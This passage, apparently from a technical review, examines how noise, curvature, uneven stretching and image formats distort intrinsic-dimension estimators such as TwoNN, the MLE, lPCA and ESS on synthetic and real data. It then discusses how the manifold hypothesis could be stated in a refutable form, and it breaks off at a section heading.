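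Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux describe the best estimator's error probability as falling like e^(−cn), where n is the number of points and c is a positive constant. This guarantees little if c is small. If c were one in a million, the bound would still be 99.5% at 5,000 points and would drop below 1% only after about 4.6 million. The constant depends on the manifold's reach and on how evenly the data is spread. Nobody knows either for real data, so a user cannot use the theorem to judge whether a sample is large enough.

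## How do noise, curvature and uneven stretching distort estimates?

Suppose 2,500 points lie at random on a flat square with sides of length 1. A point's nearest neighbour is then about 0.01 away. Now suppose each point has 50 coordinates instead of two, and the 48 new ones contain only measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise adds up over the 48 coordinates, so two points at the same place on the square are now typically √(2 × 48) × 0.01, or about 0.1, apart. The nearest neighbour is about 0.09 away, and around that distance the number of points within distance r grows roughly as r^18. TwoNN would therefore estimate the square's dimension as about 18 instead of 2.

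The square reappears at larger distances. If noise alone separates every pair of points by about t, a ball of radius r covers only a disc of radius √(r² − t²) on the square. For a flat d-dimensional manifold, the number of points in the ball then grows with the exponent

$$\frac{d\,r^2}{r^2-t^2}$$

With t = 0.1, this is 2.7 at r = 0.2 and 2.2 at r = 0.33. In general, the excess drops to 10% only when r is about 3.3 times t. In the middle of the square, a ball that large contains nearly 800 of the 2,500 points. That does little harm on a flat square, but if the sheet were rolled up with a gap of 0.2 between layers, the ball would also include points from the next layer.

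Noise dominates small neighbourhoods and large ones are not flat, a problem that Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux call the noise-curvature dilemma. The problem gets worse as the codimension rises, because t grows as the square root of the codimension. For the 4,096-pixel pictures of the letter R, noise of one grey level per pixel puts two noisy copies of the same picture a Euclidean distance of about 90 grey levels apart.

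### Noise and outliers

More data brings neighbouring points closer together, which normally improves estimates but can make them worse when there is noise. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the ten coordinates of points on a five-dimensional sphere of radius 1. The table gives average estimates for samples of 500 and 2,000 points.

| Estimator | Clean, 500 | Clean, 2,000 | Noisy, 500 | Noisy, 2,000 |
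|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| TwoNN | 4.9 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| lPCA | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| CA-PCA | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| DANCo | 6.2 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

On the clean sphere, the nearest neighbour is about 0.4 away with 500 points and 0.3 away with 2,000. The noise off the sphere also separates points by about 0.3, so in the larger sample it is as large as the distance between neighbours. This affects TwoNN and DANCo more because they use the smallest neighbourhoods. The MLE is usually less accurate than both on clean data, but noise degrades it less because it averages over more distant neighbours.

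lPCA has a different problem. The noise has a variance of 0.01 in every direction, so the variances along the sphere would have to be about 0.2 for the 5% rule to ignore it. That requires a neighbourhood with a radius of about 1.15, which is larger than the radius of the sphere. No neighbourhood small enough to be nearly flat can give the right answer under this rule.

Noise can also make an inaccurate estimator look accurate. For a 20-dimensional sphere in 40 coordinates, TwoNN gave 15.9 from 500 clean points and 20.8 from 500 noisy ones. Noise happened to raise the estimate by about as much as the small sample had lowered it. With 2,000 noisy points, the estimate rose to 22.7. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux rightly call this kind of improvement an artefact.

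Binnie and colleagues added noise to 2,500 points from each of three manifolds: a six-dimensional sphere in 11 coordinates, a ten-dimensional sphere in 11 coordinates, and the six-dimensional set of rotations of four-dimensional space in 16 coordinates. Every estimator they tested was susceptible to noise, especially when the codimension was large. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 significantly changed the results of some estimators, including lPCA and the distance-based MiND. Both still did very well on the ten-dimensional sphere, with or without noise. This is weak evidence that they are robust to noise, because that sphere has a codimension of one and neither method can give an estimate above the ambient dimension.

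CorrInt was the most robust to noise, perhaps partly because its usual underestimation offsets the effect of noise, as with TwoNN on the 20-dimensional sphere. The comparison also puts some methods at a disadvantage, because Binnie and colleagues kept the settings that worked best on the clean ten-dimensional sphere. CorrInt and GRIDE have settings meant to exclude distances at the scale of the noise, and adjusting them might have helped.

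Outliers distorted the estimates much less. To create them, Binnie and colleagues picked points at random and multiplied each coordinate by a random factor between three and six. In one comparison they did this to 125 of the 2,500 points. Most estimates barely changed, because a few distant points are rarely the nearest neighbours of other points. An outlier's own two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so in the likelihood version of TwoNN it adds one to the count of points and almost nothing to the sum of logarithms. If 5% of the points are outliers, the estimate therefore rises by only about 5%. The exception was FisherS, an estimator based on how easily a flat boundary can separate one point from all the others. Its estimates fell sharply with outliers, and also fell as Gaussian noise increased.

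### Curvature

Without noise, the size of a sphere has no effect on the estimates, because shrinking it multiplies all distances by the same factor and each neighbourhood still covers the same share of the surface. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux varied the radius from 0.01 to 100, and each of their eight estimators gave nearly the same result at every radius. When they added a fixed amount of noise, estimates were worse on a smaller sphere. They attribute this to its higher curvature, but halving the radius with the same noise is equivalent to doubling the noise on the original sphere. The experiment therefore can't show a separate effect of curvature.

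The error from curvature depends on how much the manifold bends within one neighbourhood. From 500 clean points on a one-dimensional helix, lPCA estimated the dimension as 2.75, because each neighbourhood covered a large part of a turn. With 2,000 points, the estimate was 1.00. After Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux added noise, the same increase in data lowered the estimate only from 2.97 to 2.85. More data corrects errors due to curvature only until the neighbourhoods shrink to the scale of the noise.

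The direction in which a surface bends also affects the estimate. Binnie and colleagues sampled bowls and saddles of the form z = 2x² ± y²/b², where the plus sign gives a bowl and the minus sign a saddle. They estimated the dimension at the origin, with 30 neighbourhood sizes from 20 to 165 and 1,500 repetitions per surface. lPCA returned the correct dimension, two, over a wider range of neighbourhood sizes on bowls than on saddles. It did best on bowls whose second curvature was about an eighth of the first, better than on surfaces that were straight in one direction.

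A short calculation explains most of this. Near the origin, the height of such a surface is z = ½(κ₁x² + κ₂y²), where κ₁ and κ₂ are the two principal curvatures. If the neighbours are spread evenly over a small disc of radius R, the variance of their height is

$$\operatorname{Var}(z)=\frac{R^4}{64}\left(\kappa_1^2+\kappa_2^2-\tfrac{2}{3}\kappa_1\kappa_2\right)$$

The last term arises because a point far from the centre in x has to be close to it in y. On a bowl, a large contribution to the height from one direction therefore tends to come with a small one from the other, which evens out the heights. On a saddle, the two contributions have opposite signs, so the heights spread out more. A saddle has twice the height variance of a bowl that bends equally sharply, so lPCA is more likely to count that variance as a third dimension. The formula puts the best case at κ₂ = κ₁/3, while the experiment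 put it at κ₁/8, probably because the neighbourhoods in the experiment were too large for the small-disc approximation.

A torus, the surface of a doughnut, is saddle-shaped around the hole and bowl-shaped on the outside. With 10,000 points, lPCA wrongly estimated the dimension as three mostly around the hole, and less often towards the outside.

On the bowls and saddles, the MLE's estimate rounded to two for about 28 of the 30 neighbourhood sizes, and it fell slightly as the curvature or the neighbourhood grew. The same curvature can therefore raise lPCA's estimate and lower the MLE's, so curvature alone could explain why the two disagree on real data.

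### Looking for a usable scale

One response to the dilemma is to compute the estimate at many scales and plot the results. If noise dominates at short distances and curvature at long ones, the curve should flatten at the true dimension in between. This worked for the noisy spiral on which GRIDE's estimate fell from nearly three to the true value of one as the neighbours it compared got farther apart.

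But a plateau exists only if the two scales are far enough apart. For the noisy square, the estimate is still 10% too high at a distance of 0.33, where the edges are starting to lower it. The curve passes through two without flattening, so someone who didn't know the true dimension would have no reason to pick that value. If the noise were ten times smaller, the estimate would be within 10% of two from a distance of about 0.03 onwards, leaving a long flat stretch before the edges matter.

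A flat stretch can also give a wrong estimate. For the noisy estimates in the table above, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux chose neighbourhood sizes by their stability rule, but noise still distorted the results from lPCA, CA-PCA and DANCo.

Another response is to adapt the neighbourhood to each point. With a fixed number of neighbours, k, the ball is small where data is dense and large where it is sparse, so the same k can make the ball small enough for noise to distort the estimate in one region and large enough for curvature to distort it in another. Binnie and colleagues extended the scikit-dimension package so that lPCA and the MLE can use a fixed radius instead, though this leaves points in sparse regions with few neighbours. They also mention a version of the MLE that chooses the neighbourhood size adaptively. Such methods can help when the right scale varies from place to place, but not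 at a point where the manifold bends at distances similar to the thickness of the noise.

In such cases, some researchers estimate an effective dimension instead of the true dimension. The effective dimension is the number of dimensions needed to describe the data at a chosen scale, so the noisy square is 18-dimensional at one scale and two-dimensional at another. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux note that the term has no standard definition, so two effective dimensions are comparable only if they refer to the same scale.

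### Uneven stretching

Noise adds directions outside the manifold, and stretching can hide some of the manifold's own directions. If 2,500 points lie on a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.0002 away, which is twice the width of the strip. Neighbour methods will then estimate the strip's dimension as one instead of two.

Uneven sampling can have the same effect. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux drew 2,000 points from a strongly skewed distribution on spheres of 10 and 20 dimensions, lPCA and TwoNN both gave 6.4 for each sphere. Only CA-PCA gave clearly different estimates, 8.3 and 11.4. Distant neighbours in sparse regions lower such estimates, but that does not fully explain why ten more dimensions made no difference to lPCA and TwoNN. If Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux drew the usual angular coordinates from the skewed distribution, each successive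 Cartesian coordinate of a point would contain a product of more sines. Most of these sines could be small, and the data would then have very little spread in the additional directions.

The general term for unequal spread or bending in different directions is anisotropy. It is hard to study in isolation, because stretching a sphere also makes its density and curvature vary from place to place. Das and colleagues therefore built HomID, a collection of manifolds that bend differently in different directions but look the same around every point. It uses three families:

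- A Stiefel manifold is the set of all ways to choose k perpendicular vectors of length 1, in order, in n-dimensional space. For k = 1 it is a sphere. Its dimension is nk − k(k + 1)/2, because the vectors have nk coordinates, and their lengths and right angles impose k(k + 1)/2 conditions.
- A Grassmann manifold, or Grassmannian, is the set of all k-dimensional flat subspaces through the origin. Two sets of vectors that span the same subspace count as one point, which reduces the dimension to k(n − k). The lines through the origin in ordinary space form a two-dimensional Grassmannian.
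- A flag manifold is a set of nested subspaces, such as all the ways to choose a plane through the origin and a line within it.

All points look alike because a rotation or reflection of the n-dimensional space can carry any choice of vectors or subspaces to any other, and in HomID's coordinates these moves leave all distances unchanged. Das and colleagues generate each point from a uniformly random rotation or reflection, so the density is constant. The manifolds also have no edges, so two of the usual causes of error, uneven density and edges, are absent.

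However, unlike a sphere, a manifold can bend more sharply in some directions than in others at the same point. For example, two perpendicular unit vectors in ordinary space can be recorded as six coordinates, which give a point in six-dimensional space. If one vector stays fixed and the other turns around it, this point moves on a circle of radius 1. If both vectors turn together in their common plane, it moves on a circle of radius √2. The manifold of such pairs therefore bends about 1.4 times as sharply in the first direction as in the second.

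### Results on HomID

HomID's five test families consist of two versions for Stiefel manifolds, two for Grassmannians and one flag version. For Stiefel manifolds, the matrix version lists the vectors. For Grassmannians, the projection version lists the entries of the n-by-n matrix that projects onto the subspace, and the determinant version lists the determinants of all the k-by-k blocks in a matrix whose columns span it. The second Stiefel version adds an independent k-by-k rotation or reflection to those determinants, and the flag version multiplies two lists of determinants. The table gives the average absolute relative error, so 0.10 means 10%.

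| Estimator | Grassmann (projection) | Grassmann (determinants) | Flag | Stiefel (matrix) | Stiefel (determinants) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| lPCA | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| MLE | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| ABID | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| CorrInt | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
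| DANCo | 0.19 | 0.14 | 5.47 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 1.22 |

DANCo's mean error comes almost entirely from the flag manifolds, where it returned about six times the true dimension on average. Without them, its mean error would be 0.15, lower than the MLE's. Das and colleagues found that in HomID data the distances DANCo measures often bunch up near the outer radius of the neighbourhood, as they would in a uniformly filled ball of high dimension.

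CorrInt's 75% shortfall is surprising because Binnie and colleagues found it accurate on sets of rotations. When k equals n, a Stiefel manifold is the set of all rotations and reflections of n-dimensional space, so anisotropy can't be the whole explanation. Much of the error may come from how Das and colleagues applied CorrInt. They computed a separate estimate around every data point and averaged the results, whereas CorrInt normally pools pairs of points from the whole data set.

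To judge whether these errors are unusual, they compared each manifold with a sphere of the same intrinsic and ambient dimension, using the same sample sizes and neighbourhoods. The manifolds in this comparison had between 2 and 12 dimensions. Averaged over many settings, the estimators were almost always less accurate on HomID than on the spheres. Comparisons with Gaussian distributions and flat spaces gave similar results. The exception was the determinant version of the Grassmannians.

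### How lPCA and ABID fail

Das and colleagues mainly used the version of lPCA that estimates dimension from the largest ratio between consecutive eigenvalues. On a sphere, the eigenvalues drop sharply after the last true dimension. As the sphere is stretched, this drop smooths out until there is no clear cutoff. On the projection version of a Grassmannian, the eigenvalues still dropped sharply, but in the wrong place.

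This can happen because the symmetry of a HomID manifold makes its eigenvalues fall into groups of equal values. Suppose three directions along the manifold have eigenvalues of 1, two directions into which it bends have 0.3, and the rest have 0.01. The ratio of successive eigenvalues is 3.3 after the third and 30 after the fifth, so the rule returns five instead of three. The problem disappears in very small neighbourhoods, because the eigenvalues due to bending shrink faster than those along the manifold. Not every HomID manifold showed the pattern.

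In a flat, evenly filled neighbourhood, the cosines that ABID uses are symmetric around zero. Curvature shifts them upwards because the directions to the neighbours then all lean towards the same side of the tangent space. On a sphere of radius 1, the directions to two neighbours at distance r both have a component of r/2 towards the centre, which adds r²/4 to the average cosine, or about 0.2 at r = 0.9. On stretched spheres and on HomID, the distribution of cosines was also skewed, probably because neighbours in sharply bent directions share a larger component than the others. ABID underestimated the dimension of the flag manifolds by 35%. The skew itself does not cause the error, because the estimate depends only on the average squared cosine.

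### Is anisotropy the cause?

Das and colleagues say that their results together indicate a correlation between local anisotropy and error, but they do not claim to have identified the cause. Even the claim of a correlation goes beyond their measurements, because they had no suitable measure of local anisotropy to compare with the errors. They did measure total variance, global anisotropy, correlations between coordinates, local density and local curvature, and found that none of them correlated significantly with accuracy. This makes local anisotropy a somewhat more plausible cause, but other differences between the manifolds could also explain the errors.

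The two versions of the Grassmannian have the same intrinsic dimension and both bend unevenly, but only the projection version's dimension was harder to estimate than that of matched spheres. Das and colleagues do not explain why. One difference is that a projection matrix is symmetric and has a fixed trace, so for subspaces of a ten-dimensional space, the data varies in at most 54 of the 100 dimensions. The eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix must therefore drop to zero after the 54th at the latest, which could mislead a rule that looks for the largest drop.

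The stretching experiments are also ambiguous. Das and colleagues multiplied each coordinate by its own random factor, drawn from a range that they gradually widened. Errors on spheres rose steeply, but most results on HomID barely changed. They conclude that HomID is already hard enough without stretching. But if anisotropy causes the errors, more of it should cause larger errors, unless the effect has already levelled off. The random factors may also partly average out on manifolds that extend into many coordinates, so that the stretching added little anisotropy. Results on MNIST images barely changed either. Das and colleagues regard this as a sign that their stress test is relevant to real data, but averaging over 784 pixels would have the same effect.

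The noise experiment by Das and colleagues fits the scale explanation better than the anisotropy one. Correlated noise had the same effect as equal noise in all directions, except at very high levels. Most estimates changed only when the total noise was about as large as the data, whereas Binnie and colleagues saw large changes at far lower levels. The results probably differ because Das and colleagues used neighbourhoods of up to 200 points for this test, which average over much longer distances.

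Scale also affects the comparison with spheres. When the neighbourhoods included nearly all the data, the error was smaller on HomID than on the matched spheres in 15 of the 30 combinations of estimator and family. Das and colleagues caution against reading this as good performance, because most of the errors were still large.

The comparison between the matched spheres and HomID also does not control for the number of dimensions the data spans. A d-dimensional sphere spans only d + 1 dimensions, however many coordinates it has, while most HomID manifolds bend into many more. The extra error could therefore come from bending into more directions rather than from bending unevenly. Products of two spheres would be a cleaner test. They look the same around every point, and changing the ratio of the two radii changes how unevenly they bend without changing the intrinsic dimension or the number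 of dimensions they span.

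## Can test data with known dimension resemble real data?

The Swiss roll, the spheres and HomID's manifolds have known dimensions but look nothing like real photographs, whose dimension nobody knows. An estimator could therefore be accurate on the whole standard set and wrong on photographs without anyone noticing.

One way to make test data of known dimension more like real data is to generate images from a known number of parameters. The Isomap faces are an early example, and *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* still uses them as a test set of dimension three. But 698 pictures of one face are a narrow test, and recent work has tried to make larger and more varied image sets.

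### Images from a network with few inputs

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, generated images with BigGAN, a network trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs. BigGAN turns 128 random numbers into a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. They set most of these inputs to zero and varied the rest at random. With ten free inputs, the set of images has at most ten dimensions, even though each image consists of 49,152 numbers.

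This upper bound holds because the network repeatedly multiplies by fixed matrices, adds constants and replaces negative values with zero. On any bounded set of inputs, these steps stretch distances by at most a fixed factor L. If N balls of radius r cover the inputs, then N balls of radius Lr cover the images. For d inputs, the number of balls needed grows as (1/r)^d when r shrinks. The number needed for the images can't grow faster, so their dimension is at most d. It may be lower, because the network can ignore an input.

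The table shows MLE estimates for 10,000 generated images of basenjis, a breed of dog. The last two columns are the published values multiplied by (k − 1)/(k − 2).

| Free inputs | Published, k = 3 | Published, k = 20 | Rescaled, k = 3 | Rescaled, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 12.2 | 12.5 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 20.1 |
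| 32 | 16.0 | 27.9 | 32.0 | 29.5 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 31.9 | 40.0 | 33.7 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 31.3 | 40.0 | 33.0 |

The rise in the estimates with k probably comes mostly from correcting the estimator twice, though Pope and colleagues attribute it to a bias of the MLE. Using both the harmonic mean and division by k − 2 multiplies the estimate by (k − 2)/(k − 1), which is one half at k = 3. With that factor removed, the estimates for eight inputs range from 12.2 to 12.5 across all eleven values of k that Pope and colleagues tried, compared with 6.1 to 12.0 as published.

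The rescaled estimates for 2 to 16 inputs are 10% to 56% above the upper bound. The network cannot cause this, so the estimator is wrong, perhaps because the surface bends sharply. The estimates for 64 and 128 inputs are practically the same. This resembles the MLE's usual underestimation in high dimensions, although the network may also produce fewer than 128 dimensions.

Estimates below the bound are always ambiguous in this way. For images of coffee with ten free inputs, the estimates stayed below ten, and Pope and colleagues suggest that the images have fewer than ten dimensions. One could check this by computing the rank of the network's matrix of derivatives at random inputs, since the rank is the number of independent directions in which the image can change.

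On the ten-input basenji images, TwoNN did worse than the MLE, greatly overestimating the dimension. So did GeoMLE, a variant of the MLE that corrects for curvature and uneven density, even though it had been accurate on high-dimensional cubes. Pope and colleagues therefore chose the MLE for the rest of their work. But the double correction lowers the MLE's estimates, which offsets some of its overestimation, so part of its apparent accuracy may be luck.

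Pope and colleagues also made images with a known minimum dimension by adding independent noise to CIFAR-10 photographs in a chosen number of directions. With k = 5, the MLE estimated 28 dimensions for images with at least 256, and 197 for images with at least 2,560. It correctly gave the higher estimate to the images with the higher minimum, but both estimates were about a tenth of the minimum or less. Pope and colleagues attributed the underestimates to having too few samples.

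### The same surface in different formats

Estimators that rely on neural networks face a further difficulty because networks for images differ from networks for short lists of numbers. Tempczyk, Filipiak and colleagues (2026) found in *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* that accuracy in one format does not carry over to another. Tempczyk's doctoral thesis, *Estimating local intrinsic dimension via density estimation* (2025), describes the tests in detail. They cover ESS, LIDL, FLIPD and the method of Stanczuk and colleagues, which counts normal directions.

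To turn a simple manifold into images, one takes a set of real images, computes their mean m and finds the perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … in which they vary most. A point with coordinates x₁, …, x_q then becomes the image

$$m+\sum_{i=1}^{q}x_i\,u_i$$

Tempczyk used one class of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and transformed the data using perpendicular directions of length 1. This transformation keeps all distances between points the same, so ESS and the other neighbour methods give the same estimates before and after it. Any change in a neural estimate therefore comes from the network.

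The table gives average absolute errors, in dimensions. "Padded" means that Tempczyk added zeros to the original coordinates to make 784. The Moon is a solid crescent that thins from 0.6 to 0.003.

| Manifold | True dimension | LIDL, original | LIDL, padded | LIDL, images | FLIPD, images | Normal directions, images | ESS, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gaussians | 5 | 0.9 | 22.1 | 12.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
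| Four spheres | 5 | 0.8 | 23.3 | 12.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Cube | 20 | 0.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Moon | 3 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Spiral | 1 | 0.7 | – | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

LIDL fails even when the extra coordinates are all zero, so adding coordinates is enough to make it fail. The results for LIDL and FLIPD somewhat overstate their accuracy, because Tempczyk used the true dimensions to choose their noise levels.

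These manifolds are harder versions of familiar ones, with parts that differ in width, curvature or spacing, and plotting the errors point by point shows where a method fails. On a two-dimensional funnel, ESS correctly gave two in the wide part. Further along, where neighbourhoods included the opposite wall, the estimate rose towards three. It fell again near the tip, where the funnel starts to look like a line. The average over all points was 2.2, which hides most of this variation. On the spiral, ESS was right only at the start, where the turns are far apart. Using fewer than the standard 100 neighbours helped, but a user who didn't know the true dimension would have no reason to do so.

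The scores for neural methods also depend heavily on who trains the network. Osada repeated the Moon test in 784 dimensions and got an error of 0.28 for FLIPD, a twelfth of Tempczyk's, and 97.9 for LIDL, ten times Tempczyk's. Osada's own estimator, LHSD, was less sensitive to the format than LIDL, but its error still rose from 0.23 in three dimensions to 0.69 in 784. So a good or poor score in such a test is not enough to judge a formula, because the same formula may score very differently with another network.

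### Known changes to real images

Even when a data set's dimension is unknown, researchers can change it by a known amount and check whether the estimate changes by the same amount. Tempczyk shrank the Fashion-MNIST images to 16 by 16 pixels and surrounded each with eight mirrored pieces of itself, which adds no dimensions. Changing the brightness of four or eight of these pieces at random then adds four or eight dimensions. Enlarging the original images by interpolation, or raising every pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) to a fixed power, should leave the dimension unchanged.

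On the small images, the average estimates were 15 for ESS, 56 for FLIPD, 133 for the normal-direction method and 139 for LIDL. The next table shows how these estimates changed. The rows for added brightness changes start from the framed images, and the other rows start from the small images.

| Change | True change | ESS | FLIPD | LIDL | Normal directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored frame | 0 | −0.5 | +154 | +88 | +9 |
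| Four brightness changes | +4 | +0.3 | −44 | +8 | +2 |
| Eight brightness changes | +8 | +1.9 | −16 | +30 | +12 |
| Enlarged to 32 by 32 | 0 | −2.5 | +74 | +58 | −1 |
| Fourth root of each pixel | 0 | −0.4 | −6 | −34 | −35 |
| Fourth power of each pixel | 0 | +2.7 | +86,299 | −57 | −48 |

The normal-direction method came closest on average for the brightness changes and the enlargement, but its estimates for single images varied widely and sometimes changed by more than half after the frame was added. ESS was the steadiest under changes that should have no effect, but it also barely responded to those that should. When eight dimensions were added, its estimate rose by less than two.

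The last two rows are a less fair test. The fourth root turns a pixel one grey level above black into one at a quarter of full brightness, while the fourth power makes it practically black. Both leave the dimension unchanged in the limit of tiny distances, but an estimator works at a finite scale, where they change which variations are visible. FLIPD's estimate of 86,355 is still clearly wrong, because images with 256 pixels can't have a dimension above 256.

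Tempczyk also drew new images from known parameters. Each shows one to four coloured arrows on a black background. Each arrow has six parameters: two for position, one for rotation and three for colour. The images therefore have an intrinsic dimension of 6, 12, 18 or 24.

No method came close to the true dimensions, which averaged 15. The normal-direction method's estimates averaged 456, with some around 3,000, and FLIPD's ranged from about −20 to 40. Kamkari and colleagues had found that FLIPD ranked points by dimension without mistakes on simple mixtures of manifolds in ten or fewer coordinates. ESS averaged 14.7, but it gave about 15 however many arrows there were. Its mean error was 6.2, compared with 6 for answering 15 every time.

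Tempczyk suspects that the surface has many corners. As the edge of an arrow crosses a pixel, the pixel's brightness changes steadily and then stops changing, so the path through pixel space turns abruptly. All the estimators assume that a small enough neighbourhood looks flat, which is never true at a corner. Photographs also have sharp edges, so real data may well have the same problem.

### Images with measured curvature

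When an estimator fails on arrows, it is hard to know why, because nobody has measured how sharply the surface bends. Koulakis and Seibold built image sets for which one can. They started from two existing collections:

- dSprites consists of 64-by-64-pixel images of a square, an ellipse and a heart. Four factors vary: horizontal position, vertical position, size and rotation. Koulakis and Seibold rendered 16 values of each in every combination, or 65,536 images per shape.
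- COIL-20 consists of photographs of 20 objects on a turntable. They kept 18 views of each object and added 16 rotations within the image and 16 sizes, which makes three factors and 4,608 images per object.

On such a grid, one can estimate how the image changes with a factor by subtracting the image one step back from the image one step ahead and dividing by twice the step. Halving the step h cuts the error to about a quarter. These derivatives give the tangent space and the volume factor J described earlier, and further differences give the scalar curvature, a single number for how volumes near a point differ from those in flat space. For the reach, Koulakis and Seibold go through pairs of images p and q and take the smallest value of

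$$\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\,\times\,\text{distance from } q \text{ to the tangent space at } p}$$

On a sphere of radius 1, a point at distance r from p lies r²/2 from the tangent space at p. Dividing r² by twice that distance to the tangent space gives 1 for every pair of points, which is the correct reach.

On spheres, a torus and a hyperboloid, where the true curvature is known, this method was much more accurate than a general-purpose estimator, even when that estimator used the best neighbourhood size at every point. Koulakis and Seibold acknowledge that the comparison favours their method, because only their method is given the grid. The true values for the images are unknown, so they could only test whether the estimates stabilise as the grid gets finer. Volume was fairly stable, while curvature and reach were less so. Beyond some point a finer grid makes the estimates worse, because neighbouring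 images then differ mainly in how the shape happens to fall on the pixels.

They used the data to examine theorems about manifold fitting, which means reconstructing the surface from n sample points. The error is the largest distance between the true surface and the reconstruction. Genovese and colleagues proved in 2012 that, with a little noise, the best possible worst-case error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2 + d)). For a specific algorithm and very little noise, a 2018 bound by Fefferman and colleagues shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). Neither exponent depends on the number of pixels. For a four-dimensional surface (d = 4), halving the error takes about 8 times as much data at the first rate and 16 times as much at the second.

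Koulakis and Seibold fitted a flat d-dimensional space to the nearest training images of each test image and measured the largest error over 500 test images. As they added data, the error fell at a rate closer to n^(−1/d). A neural network that compresses and reconstructs the images improved at that rate or more slowly. The constants in the theorems are practically impossible to compute, so Koulakis and Seibold chose them afterwards to fit the bounds around the measured curve. The results therefore concern only the rate. Both theorems also assume a surface without edges, but position and size have minimum and maximum values, which create edges.

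They attribute the rate to their flat fits. This is doubtful because the gap between a smooth surface and a flat fit shrinks as the square of the neighbourhood's radius. The radius shrinks as n^(−1/d), so flat fits should eventually reach a rate of n^(−2/d). The observed rate may be slower because the neighbourhoods were still too large, or because the surface has corners like those of the arrows, where the gap shrinks only in proportion to the radius.

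Generating images from a grid of factor values works for up to four or five dimensions. With 16 values per factor, five factors take about a million images per shape, and ten would take about a trillion. A regular grid would also push TwoNN's estimate far too high, because the images one step ahead of and one step behind any given image are almost equally far from it. To test dimension estimators, a tester would have to draw the factor values at random instead.

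### What a passed test implies for real data

None of the generated image sets can support the manifold hypothesis, because they lie on a manifold by construction. They only test the estimator, and good results on them apply to real images only to the extent that the two sets are similar. For BigGAN's images, that means the real set must have a similar number of samples, similar curvature and a dimension in the range where the estimate still rises with the true dimension. The MLE gave similar estimates for images generated from 64 and from 128 inputs, so an estimate in the thirties from 10,000 photographs would not be evidence against a dimension of 128.

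Passing a test on images with measured geometry can support a more specific conclusion, such as that an estimator works as long as neighbours are closer than a tenth of the reach. But nobody knows the reach for photographs, and applying the rule to them would also require assuming that it still holds far above five dimensions.

An estimator must at least give the same result in every format. The neighbour methods do this automatically, even where they are wrong, as ESS was on most of the spiral.

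Adding known dimensions to real images comes closest to the actual problem, and anyone can do it with their own data. An estimator that passes can be trusted to compare the original with the altered version. Its estimates may still be wrong in absolute terms, since an estimator that is always 100 too high would also pass. The added directions may also be easier to detect than those already in the data, because the tester decides how strong they are. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass. If ESS misses six of eight dimensions added to Fashion-MNIST, its estimate of 15 for the original images could be missing many more.

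## Can a data set refute the manifold hypothesis?

An estimator returns a dimension for any data, including data that lies on no manifold, so an estimate alone cannot refute the hypothesis. A data set can refute the hypothesis only if it is stated in a form that some possible data would contradict.

### Three different claims

People who invoke the manifold hypothesis may mean any of these:

- The data has a low pointwise dimension.
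- The data lies exactly on a smooth manifold.
- The data lies close to a smooth manifold of low dimension, at a stated scale.

Points spread along two crossing lines have dimension one but do not lie on a smooth manifold, because the lines together do not look like a piece of a single line near the crossing. A 3,000-dimensional sphere in 4,096 coordinates is a smooth manifold, but not a low-dimensional one. The noisy pictures of the letter R do not have a low dimension or lie on a surface, but they are close to a four-dimensional surface at scales above the noise.

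For digital images, only the claim of closeness at a stated scale can be refuted. Stored images form a finite set of points, which counts as a zero-dimensional manifold. Both exact claims are therefore true of any stored data, including random pixels.

### Why dimension, volume and reach all need limits

A data set also cannot refute the claim that it lies close to a manifold unless the claim restricts the manifold, because a curve can pass through any finite set of points. A lower limit on the reach excludes such a curve in a unit square, but not in high dimensions. For example, suppose 10,000 points lie at distance 1 from the origin along 10,000 perpendicular axes. Each point is about 1.4 from every other, so a curve with a reach of 0.1 can pass through them all. The curve would have to be about 14,000 long, so a limit on length excludes it.

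For surfaces, a limit on area is not enough either. A tube of radius r and length L has area 2πrL, which approaches zero as r shrinks. A closed surface with a total area of 1 can therefore have thin tubes running to any number of points. The reach of a tube is at most its radius, so a lower limit on the reach excludes arbitrarily thin tubes.

With such limits, data can contradict the hypothesis. For example, a closed curve of length at most 100 can come within 0.25 of at most 200 of the same 10,000 points, because it must travel at least 0.5 between coming that close to one point and that close to another. The other 9,800 points are farther away, so the mean squared distance is at least 0.98 × 0.25², or about 0.06. The points therefore refute the claim that a curve of length 100 fits them with a mean squared distance of 0.05, but not the same claim for a length of 20,000.

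### The test of Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan

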